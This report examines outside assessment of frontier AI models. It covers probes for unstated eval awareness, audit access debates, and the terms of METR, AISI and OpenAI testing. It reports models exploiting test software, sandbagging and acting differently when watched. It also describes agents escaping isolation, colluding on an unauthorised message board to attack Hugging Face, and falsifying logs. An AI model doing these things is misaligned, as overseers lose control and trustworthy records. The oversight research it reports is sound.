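### Looking for recognition inside the model

A model's written reasoning reveals awareness of being tested only when the model states it. Most of the open-weight models surveyed in *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* almost never mentioned being tested. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models examined. Apollo Research cites a similar gap in Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, with stated awareness at 0.8 per cent and unstated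 awareness at 6.5 per cent.

Such figures are hard to check because nobody knows what the model recognised. A probe might be responding to the style of exam questions even if the model hasn't concluded that it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues tried to solve this by training a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then used three white-box methods to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity before the symbol appeared.

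| Method | Best median score on four sets of prompts (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|
| Jacobian Lens, which translates internal activity into likely words | 0.717 |
| Linear probes | 0.661 |
| Activation Oracles, AI models that answer questions about internal activity | 0.632 |

Even these scores overstate how well the methods work, because they come from the best of many versions of each method. The Jacobian Lens scored 0.821 on conversations with real users but was no better than chance on another set. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable yet. Their experiment used one model, whose symbol appeared mostly on exam-style questions and much less often on safety tests. The methods might therefore do better or worse on safety tests, which matter most.

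Assessors may learn more by changing what the model thinks is happening. In the o3 experiment, researchers edited the model's reasoning, which ordinary users can't do. Anthropic suppressed internal activity linked to awareness of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Assessors could run a test with and without these changes and report the difference, but for a closed model they would need the developer to give them the means to make the changes.

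Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have those controls, along with raw reasoning, internal activity, versions with fewer safeguards and permission to train the model. It also says evaluators must assume that awareness always affects black-box results. That goes beyond the evidence, given the findings of Knecht and colleagues, and Apollo Research, as an evaluator, would benefit from the access. But an assessor who can't test for the effect has no good way to rule it out.

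### The argument against relying on black-box access

The case for deeper access predates these experiments. As of January 2024, the publicly known outside audits of the leading closed models had relied on black-box access, and some companies opposed deeper access. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than looking at its source code.

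*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Auditors with black-box access can therefore find faults but can't show that there are none. A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

They added that white-box access lets auditors calculate which inputs are most likely to make a model fail, study its internal workings, and train it to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. They also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, code and the developer's own test results, which would help auditors decide where to look. They concluded that deeper access allows much more scrutiny, and that auditors should always disclose what access they had.

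The later experiments most strongly support this argument's claim about training, because AISI's investigators could bring out every sandbagging model's full ability by training it on one correct answer. The game run by Marks and colleagues only weakly supports giving auditors training data.

The claim about studying internal workings has held up less well. White-box tools did worse than the best black-box methods in AuditBench and raised false alarms in AISI's game. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that such methods were imperfect, but suggested that if a classifier couldn't detect a user's politics in a model's internal activity, this would be good evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers to those politics. The experiment by Donnelly and colleagues gives reason to doubt this kind of inference, because their methods often failed to detect recognition that was affecting the model's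 output.

Black-box access is therefore not enough to find a well-concealed fault, and adding white-box access doesn't make an audit sufficient either. Black-box tests are still necessary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, since it gives direct evidence of how the system behaves and avoids some of the risks of stronger access.

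### Security and skill

One of those risks is theft of the model. Casper and colleagues proposed a controlled interface or work on the developer's premises as safeguards, and Charnock and colleagues proposed the same two years later. Casper and colleagues pointed out that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, and that financial auditors handle secrets under contracts and professional rules. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also set out technical safeguards for remote evaluations.

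Casper and colleagues conceded that an auditor using a controlled interface could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal measurements, and that researchers had not yet worked out how to make such an interface both flexible and secure. Developers may find it easier to let assessors train a model, because OpenAI already let customers do this with GPT-3.5 without giving them its weights. A developer would still need to control what assessors did with a dangerous model after training it.

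The shortage of skills may be harder to fix. Training a large model properly can take weeks or months of adjustment, and an outsider who does it badly may wrongly conclude that the model lacks an ability. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers share their code and settings to reduce this work. Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could feasibly learn. But it argues that detecting a scheming model, one that covertly pursues its own aims, takes different skills, which an outside group could build by working with several developers.

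Even specialists need time to use the access they get. AISI's investigators prepared most of their methods in advance, then spent up to 240 person-hours on five models in the final game. For a team of four, that is about a week and a half of full-time work, already longer than outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

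## Case reports of outside testing and document review

Most of the evidence on outside assessments of frontier models comes from the assessors' own accounts, because nobody knows what an assessor should find in a real model, as the organisers of an auditing game do. These accounts usually state what access the company gave, and some list what it wouldn't let the assessors publish. The accounts may be too favourable to developers, because assessors have an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

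### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

OpenAI published its terms for outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, checking for confidential material and factual errors. It offers to compensate every tester with money or free use of its models, though some decline. The compensation never depends on the results. Testers normally get a model meant for the public, but OpenAI gives some of them a helpful-only version, access to the model's reasoning, or unpublished information when a test requires it.

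The contract extracts OpenAI published with this description are stricter. They require written approval before publication and don't limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing. They also make the contract itself confidential, along with anything a tester learns from a model version that isn't publicly available at the time of publication. A tester who studied a helpful-only version would therefore still need permission to publish the results after the ordinary version came out. One extract ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the results would describe an obsolete model.

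OpenAI has approved some unflattering reports, including METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often. Readers would probably never hear about a report that OpenAI refused to approve.

### METR's tests before release

METR lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which have open weights.

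METR described its short April 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini as "preliminary". METR found that o3 often passed research-engineering tasks by exploiting the test software instead of doing the work. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes an outsider's later attempt to repeat this finding.

METR had more evidence when it assessed GPT-5 four months later. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading (*Progress Report*, 2025). METR also used AI to review the model's reasoning. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. That judgement needs some caution, because the investigators in AISI's auditing game also read transcripts and still missed sandbagging models.

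METR's Lucas Sato later listed what the public report left out:

- details and exact wording of the assurance checklist
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August, six days before it published

According to Sato, none of this changed METR's conclusions. But METR relied on OpenAI's assurances in the checklist, and readers can't tell exactly what OpenAI promised without seeing the checklist's wording.

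METR then assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, building on its GPT-5 report. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR considered the model a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, partly because OpenAI had made no risk-relevant changes to its design or training incentives. Reusing an earlier assessment saves time, but any mistake in it carries over to the new one.

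By June 2026 METR's access had grown again. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR still couldn't produce a robust time horizon, because the estimate depended on how METR treated cheating. Better access can help assessors see a problem like this without giving them a way to solve it. METR said that OpenAI's legal and communications teams both had to approve the report. A communications team normally protects a company's reputation, so requiring its approval is harder to justify than a check for trade secrets.

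### Government tests of 2026 models

Government institutes can work with a company over a long period. The UK's AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, using specially configured versions of OpenAI's systems and meeting the company about once a week, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). CAISI, the American institute, found flaws that could have let an attacker take over an OpenAI agent's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

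Even when a developer and an evaluator cooperate closely, the evaluation may not cover the version that reaches the public. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets around a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem. It also said that outside testers it had engaged confirmed the launch version blocked every verified serious jailbreak for hacking. AISI could not properly test that version itself. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked. The fix may well have been good, but AISI's published result described safeguards that OpenAI had since changed.

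OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). AISI had tested it before release but did not publish its findings until 28 September. In simulated security tests with the hacking filters off, Astra went outside its instructions and completed supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people rely on. It did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

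AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the test to listed local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target, so vague instructions don't fully explain the behaviour. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A human supervisor might have refused, so the rate could be lower in supervised work. AISI's own main concern was that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI found information from earlier incidents valuable for assessing models, but warned that assessors also need ways to find failures no earlier model has shown.

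Assessors can also reach seemingly conflicting conclusions about the same model. The security company Irregular found that Astra posed a meaningful risk to real systems, but its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. In December, AISI reported that Astra had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI also called hardened, in all 11 completed runs. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

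The conditions AISI disclosed may explain the difference. Zero Energy had no human defenders, its systems lacked recent security updates, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and a tester who stopped sooner might have seen it fail. Both reports use the word "hardened", but that word alone would not have let a reader make sense of the two results.

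News coverage can omit these details. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra finished in 5 hours 18 minutes at a cost of $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so the article presumably reported the fastest run. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks by then. OpenAI pointed out that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards.

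Outside testing can do harm. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of one of its hacking evaluations. Of the 19 actions AISI identified, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol with its hacking filters off. AISI contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. A company could cite this as a reason not to give assessors a model with fewer safeguards, although OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents in tests of their own models that year.

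### A review of OpenAI's methods

Outsiders sometimes can't realistically run a test themselves. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what an attacker might achieve. Few organisations outside the large AI companies could have repeated this work, so OpenAI asked METR and others to review its methods instead.

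METR received a draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI had retrained in the same way. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, improved the tests or the elicitation, and would take no more than 14 business days to carry out. It did not ask METR to assess the model's overall capabilities or whether releasing the weights was wise.

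METR made 17 recommendations.

| Subject | Recommendations | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out dangerous capabilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI counted nine, probably because it included one recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed. METR had marked six of the 17 recommendations as urgent, and judged from OpenAI's published paper that the company had implemented five of those.

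One urgent recommendation from METR was to check ProtocolQA, the test of laboratory procedures, more thoroughly. OpenAI's o3 had beaten human experts on all of the company's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so that result was especially important. An earlier version of the test had overestimated models' performance. OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models, so METR had improved the evidence without running the model.

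OpenAI only partly addressed one urgent recommendation, which was to explain what results would make a model "High" capability, the level at which its framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI first replied that it made this decision through a "holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR could therefore judge whether the tests were good, but not whether the results supported OpenAI's conclusion.

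METR published its account of the review in October 2025, after OpenAI required one substantive edit. METR had compared the final paper with an earlier draft when it discussed the thresholds, and OpenAI asked it to remove the comparison because drafts are confidential. Readers know about the edit only because METR described what it had removed. METR says the edit didn't affect its conclusions, but readers lost information on the subject where METR was least satisfied.

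### Assessing the risk argument

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and SecureBio has run a pilot review of one. Such reviewers can challenge a company's reasoning, but they still start from the company's account of its own risks. In the Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR instead wrote the risk assessment itself.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise and covers only the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, giving METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' reasoning, and to unpublished information such as how the companies used the models internally. METR also surveyed 349 technical staff about how they use AI at work.

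METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without humans knowing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment. This is a cautious claim about what could have happened, and doesn't mean that METR found one.

METR had more freedom to publish than OpenAI's usual terms allow. METR says in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* that the companies could decide which unpublished evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control. METR also gave each company a private report. It told readers of the public report that, apart from omissions it had marked, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on that, but without this statement they would have no idea how much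 the redactions mattered.

### Two investigations of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal hacking tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face. On 26 August, OpenAI published its findings, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually full account of what the outside investigators could and couldn't see.

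| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to July, including earlier training | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
| Subject | Security, causes in training, missed warnings and remedies | Seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour |
| Evidence | Its own systems, logs and training records | More than 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
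| People | Its own staff, with outside advisers including CrowdStrike | Three people, on site for six days |
| Control over publication | Its own decision | OpenAI could redact unpublished information, apart from the general scope and terms of the work |

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. It first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators questioned how OpenAI had collected these and noted gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler, broader search, including some they already had.

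The investigators then tested whether the larger collection was complete. They picked 100 of the agents' messages to each other at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90 per cent of the relevant message activity. Assessors rarely have such a direct check on what a company gives them.

#### Where the accounts agree and differ

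Both investigations found that an internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, was responsible for most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Both also found that impossible tasks encouraged the agents to cheat, and that many agents were trying to satisfy a scoring rule that OpenAI didn't use.

OpenAI and METR give different figures for the number of impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, had never been solved by an OpenAI model. METR cites an estimate by the test's designers that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets are impossible to break into in the intended way. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the final answer, so a model could pass an impossible task by getting the answer some other way.

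The accounts also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said a primary driver was the search for solutions online, although it also described the agents' efforts to satisfy the scorer. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better wouldn't stop an agent looking for information about the scorer.

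The agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI supplied METR's data and used METR's work in its own analysis. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its findings was outside the agreed scope. Hugging Face provided some separate confirmation by reporting that it cut off the agents on 13 July, the date OpenAI and METR give for the end of the attack.

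#### What the outsiders added

METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. People had previously thought that only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

They also found that agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Every case they found was small and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI didn't copy the message board until 20 July, a day after agents gained control of some of its internal systems. Investigators who rely on a model's logs may therefore need to check that the model hasn't altered them.

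The investigators couldn't read all the evidence themselves because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse them. They received this access for free, and it was worth about $400,000. Sol produced over a thousand pages of analysis, but it overlooked a large amount of data in one case and played down deceptive behaviour in another. METR didn't catch Sol lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

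OpenAI limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how it had trained the research model. METR disclosed that it had considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this concern had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

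### What a test of the final version misses

Testing a model just before release can show what customers, including attackers, will be able to do with it, but reveals much less about what has already happened inside the company. OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages during a training run on 12 May, and had found a way onto the internet by 26 May. On 26 June, the day METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, agents in an OpenAI hacking test gained administrator access to an internal system. METR could not have discovered this by testing the final version of Sol.

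OpenAI didn't plan to release the model mainly responsible for the later attack, so that model was not going to have a pre-release test. Even if METR had tested it, METR might have missed the danger by running each agent separately. The attack depended on hundreds of agents sharing discoveries through a system that OpenAI had provided for installing software.

Records from training would have been more useful. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe its systems and unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. An internal team had already seen some of the agents' messages in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to the activity, but they were advised that they didn't need to stop the test, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some of the early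 signs.

The METR and Redwood investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators also couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and closed to its own researchers. METR now wants outside experts investigating serious incidents to be able to run the models and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

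Some outside assessments already cover internal use. AISI has tested the systems that companies use to monitor their own agents, and METR's Frontier Risk Report covered models that the public couldn't use. METR published that report a week after the first message appeared at OpenAI, but the four weeks it examined had ended about eight weeks before the message. To notice such a change as it happened, assessors would have to stay inside a company for longer or return often. METR's next risk assessment, of Anthropic, ran from August to October 2026.

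## Case reports of assessors working inside companies

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It examined the company's research rather than any single model. METR wanted to know how much Anthropic's AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors, because a large effect could make dangerous capabilities appear suddenly. Tests of released models give only part of the answer, and the rest has to come from unreleased models, computing records and what the staff know.

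METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. METR calls its access to Anthropic's internal data unprecedented, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### What METR saw

METR's staff on the project added up to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic provided. It included:

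- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- the history of improvements in training methods and efficiency
- the computing power Anthropic used for training
- staff numbers, and which people had contributed to which advances
- the amount of code staff produced, and spending on AI agents
- internal surveys of how much AI helped each team
- documents on research that AI had carried out by itself
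- about 15 interviews with key staff

The interviews had a wide but predefined scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few other items it considered too sensitive. METR worked most closely with the two Anthropic researchers it believed knew the most about measuring the acceleration. These researchers collected data, did analysis and gave METR feedback. Outsiders probably couldn't have made sense of so much material in eleven weeks without such help, but it meant that METR relied on Anthropic's experts to help it check Anthropic's account.

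In the Hugging Face investigation, METR was able to pick messages at random and look for the matching transcripts. That kind of check works for logs, but it can't show what someone would have said about an excluded topic.

### The estimate and its range

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

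The confidence interval doesn't include uncertainty about how to analyse the data. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 there is hardly any acceleration to explain. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

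METR also lists reasons the measurement could be too high or too low. The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much a new model could do in practice.

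Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Most of the METR staff on the project hold this view, though some disagreement remains.

METR had not expected this result. Progress normally speeds up markedly only with a large increase in staff, computing or some other input, because each advance tends to be harder than the last. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Because METR changed its mind, its estimate is less likely to simply reflect what it expected to find, though the estimate could still be wrong.

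### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR thinks AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but considers this share very uncertain. In the invented example, 80 per cent would be about 7 of the 9 extra points a year. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, but it is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration.

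Anthropic staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people and makes few contributions entirely by itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Staff had reported half that for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

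Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed is not the same as the company's. If half the time on a project goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on waiting for experiments to finish, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Workers may also overestimate the benefit. In METR's earlier survey of technical workers, the median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, and METR doubted even that.

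### Publishing conclusions without evidence

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it, and METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR was able to publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed much of the support for them.

METR distinguishes this freedom to publish conclusions from what it calls "evidence transparency", which means that members of the public can judge the evidence themselves, compare it with evidence from elsewhere and reach their own conclusions. METR says that its report does not achieve this, and that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than it should on such an important question.

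The redactions matter more because the missing evidence is hard to interpret. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. Other experts could read the same 100 pages and reasonably disagree with METR. Readers could more easily rely on a trusted witness for a simple count, such as the number of models that passed a test.

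Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had made a more general argument for publishing evidence, writing in a personal capacity. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to treat outside assessment mainly as verification or auditing, because companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. She thinks nobody can develop proper standards while everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. A financial auditor, by comparison, applies accounting rules that others have already agreed, so readers can trust the verdict without seeing every invoice.

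METR's report includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR says that the table and notes in the text together cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although it couldn't describe some of them clearly without revealing the redacted information. Readers therefore know roughly where evidence is missing, but they can check some conclusions much more fully than others.

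| Conclusion | What readers can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are growing 1.9 times as fast as before | The trend among released models | The scores of unreleased models |
| Overall progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast | Whether this fits the published estimates | How METR weighed the redacted evidence |
| Faster growth in training computing power is not the cause | Very little | Anthropic's computing figures |
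| AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration | The poll results, and METR's reasons for doubting them | How METR arrived at the share |
| No major bottleneck is likely to stop progress in the next 12 months | METR's own doubts about this conclusion | The analysis of the possible bottlenecks |
| Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration | The wording of the public report | Most of the private version |

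The benchmark trend is the easiest conclusion to check, but an outsider might well get a different answer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models. Three of these, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. If Anthropic releases the newer models, outsiders can test them and complete the comparison.

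The conclusion about bottlenecks may be the most important one for predicting what happens next, but it is much harder to check. METR saw no sign that a shortage of new algorithms, computing power or data would soon stop progress. It also says its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks, so readers can't judge whether more information might have changed METR's view again.

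### The public and private risk reports

METR also used its access to compare two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a factor of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

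METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. If that figure was right, the public statement was correct, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean something much lower. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

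METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of risk. After reading METR's November report, Cotra went further and said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold its policy sets for "dramatic acceleration".

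No test of a released model could have revealed the difference between the two versions. Through embedded access, the public got a specific correction to the company's statement, though most of the supporting evidence stayed private.

### Anthropic's defence of the redactions

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he gave two reasons for them: the details of what is driving the speedup are commercially sensitive, and publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risk that METR is worried about. McCandlish thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

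Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and would accept the redactions if there were no other way to get the report. He still wanted fewer of them, and he supports Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. Brinsa objects less to the speedup than to the difference between what Anthropic told the public in August and what it told METR.

McCandlish's roadmap argument is convincing for training methods, which a competitor could copy. It is weaker for the size of an effect, because knowing that progress has doubled doesn't tell a competitor how to double its own. Readers can't judge how far the argument applies, because they don't know what Anthropic removed, and the same redaction may protect both public safety and the company's profits.

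Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, in what KSL said could be the largest such sale ever. Evidence of rapid progress might attract investors, but it might also alarm regulators, so the planned sale doesn't show whether Anthropic would have wanted the report to find faster or slower progress.

A confidential review by a second group, such as a congressional committee or a government institute, would answer much of the objection. The group could judge whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions without passing it to Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic promised to publish within weeks its own analysis of the speed of its progress, but that would not be a second outside judgement.

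### The terms Anthropic announced in October

McCandlish said that METR's work on this assessment began well before Anthropic's new programme for embedded assessors and was separate from it. The November report is therefore a poor guide to what the programme's terms will allow.

The programme grew out of a promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to embed outside evaluators in the company. He made it on 12 September 2026, when he also called for AI companies to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that OpenAI would do the same. In the difficult negotiations that followed, both companies sought significant control over what assessors could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A person familiar with the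 talks told Reuters that Anthropic later became more open.

On 14 October, METR published its own proposal, which asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let assessors publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic is developing three tiers of access.

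| Tier | Access | Publication | Known assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the assessor can challenge publicly | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio's task is to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterward. Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, was also at an early stage and more limited than METR's.

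Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

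Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. UA.News gives customer data, privileged information and model architecture as examples. None of these obviously covers staff numbers or growth in computing power, so a report under these terms might include the kind of evidence that Anthropic could have removed in November. But the list may be incomplete, and Anthropic, which describes information about computing and training as commercially sensitive, could interpret "architecture" broadly.

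Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is fair for office space and daily access, but Anthropic chose METR, and banks don't choose their inspectors. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no fee, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic gave it free tokens for the November report, and that METR used them mostly to analyse data.

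### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

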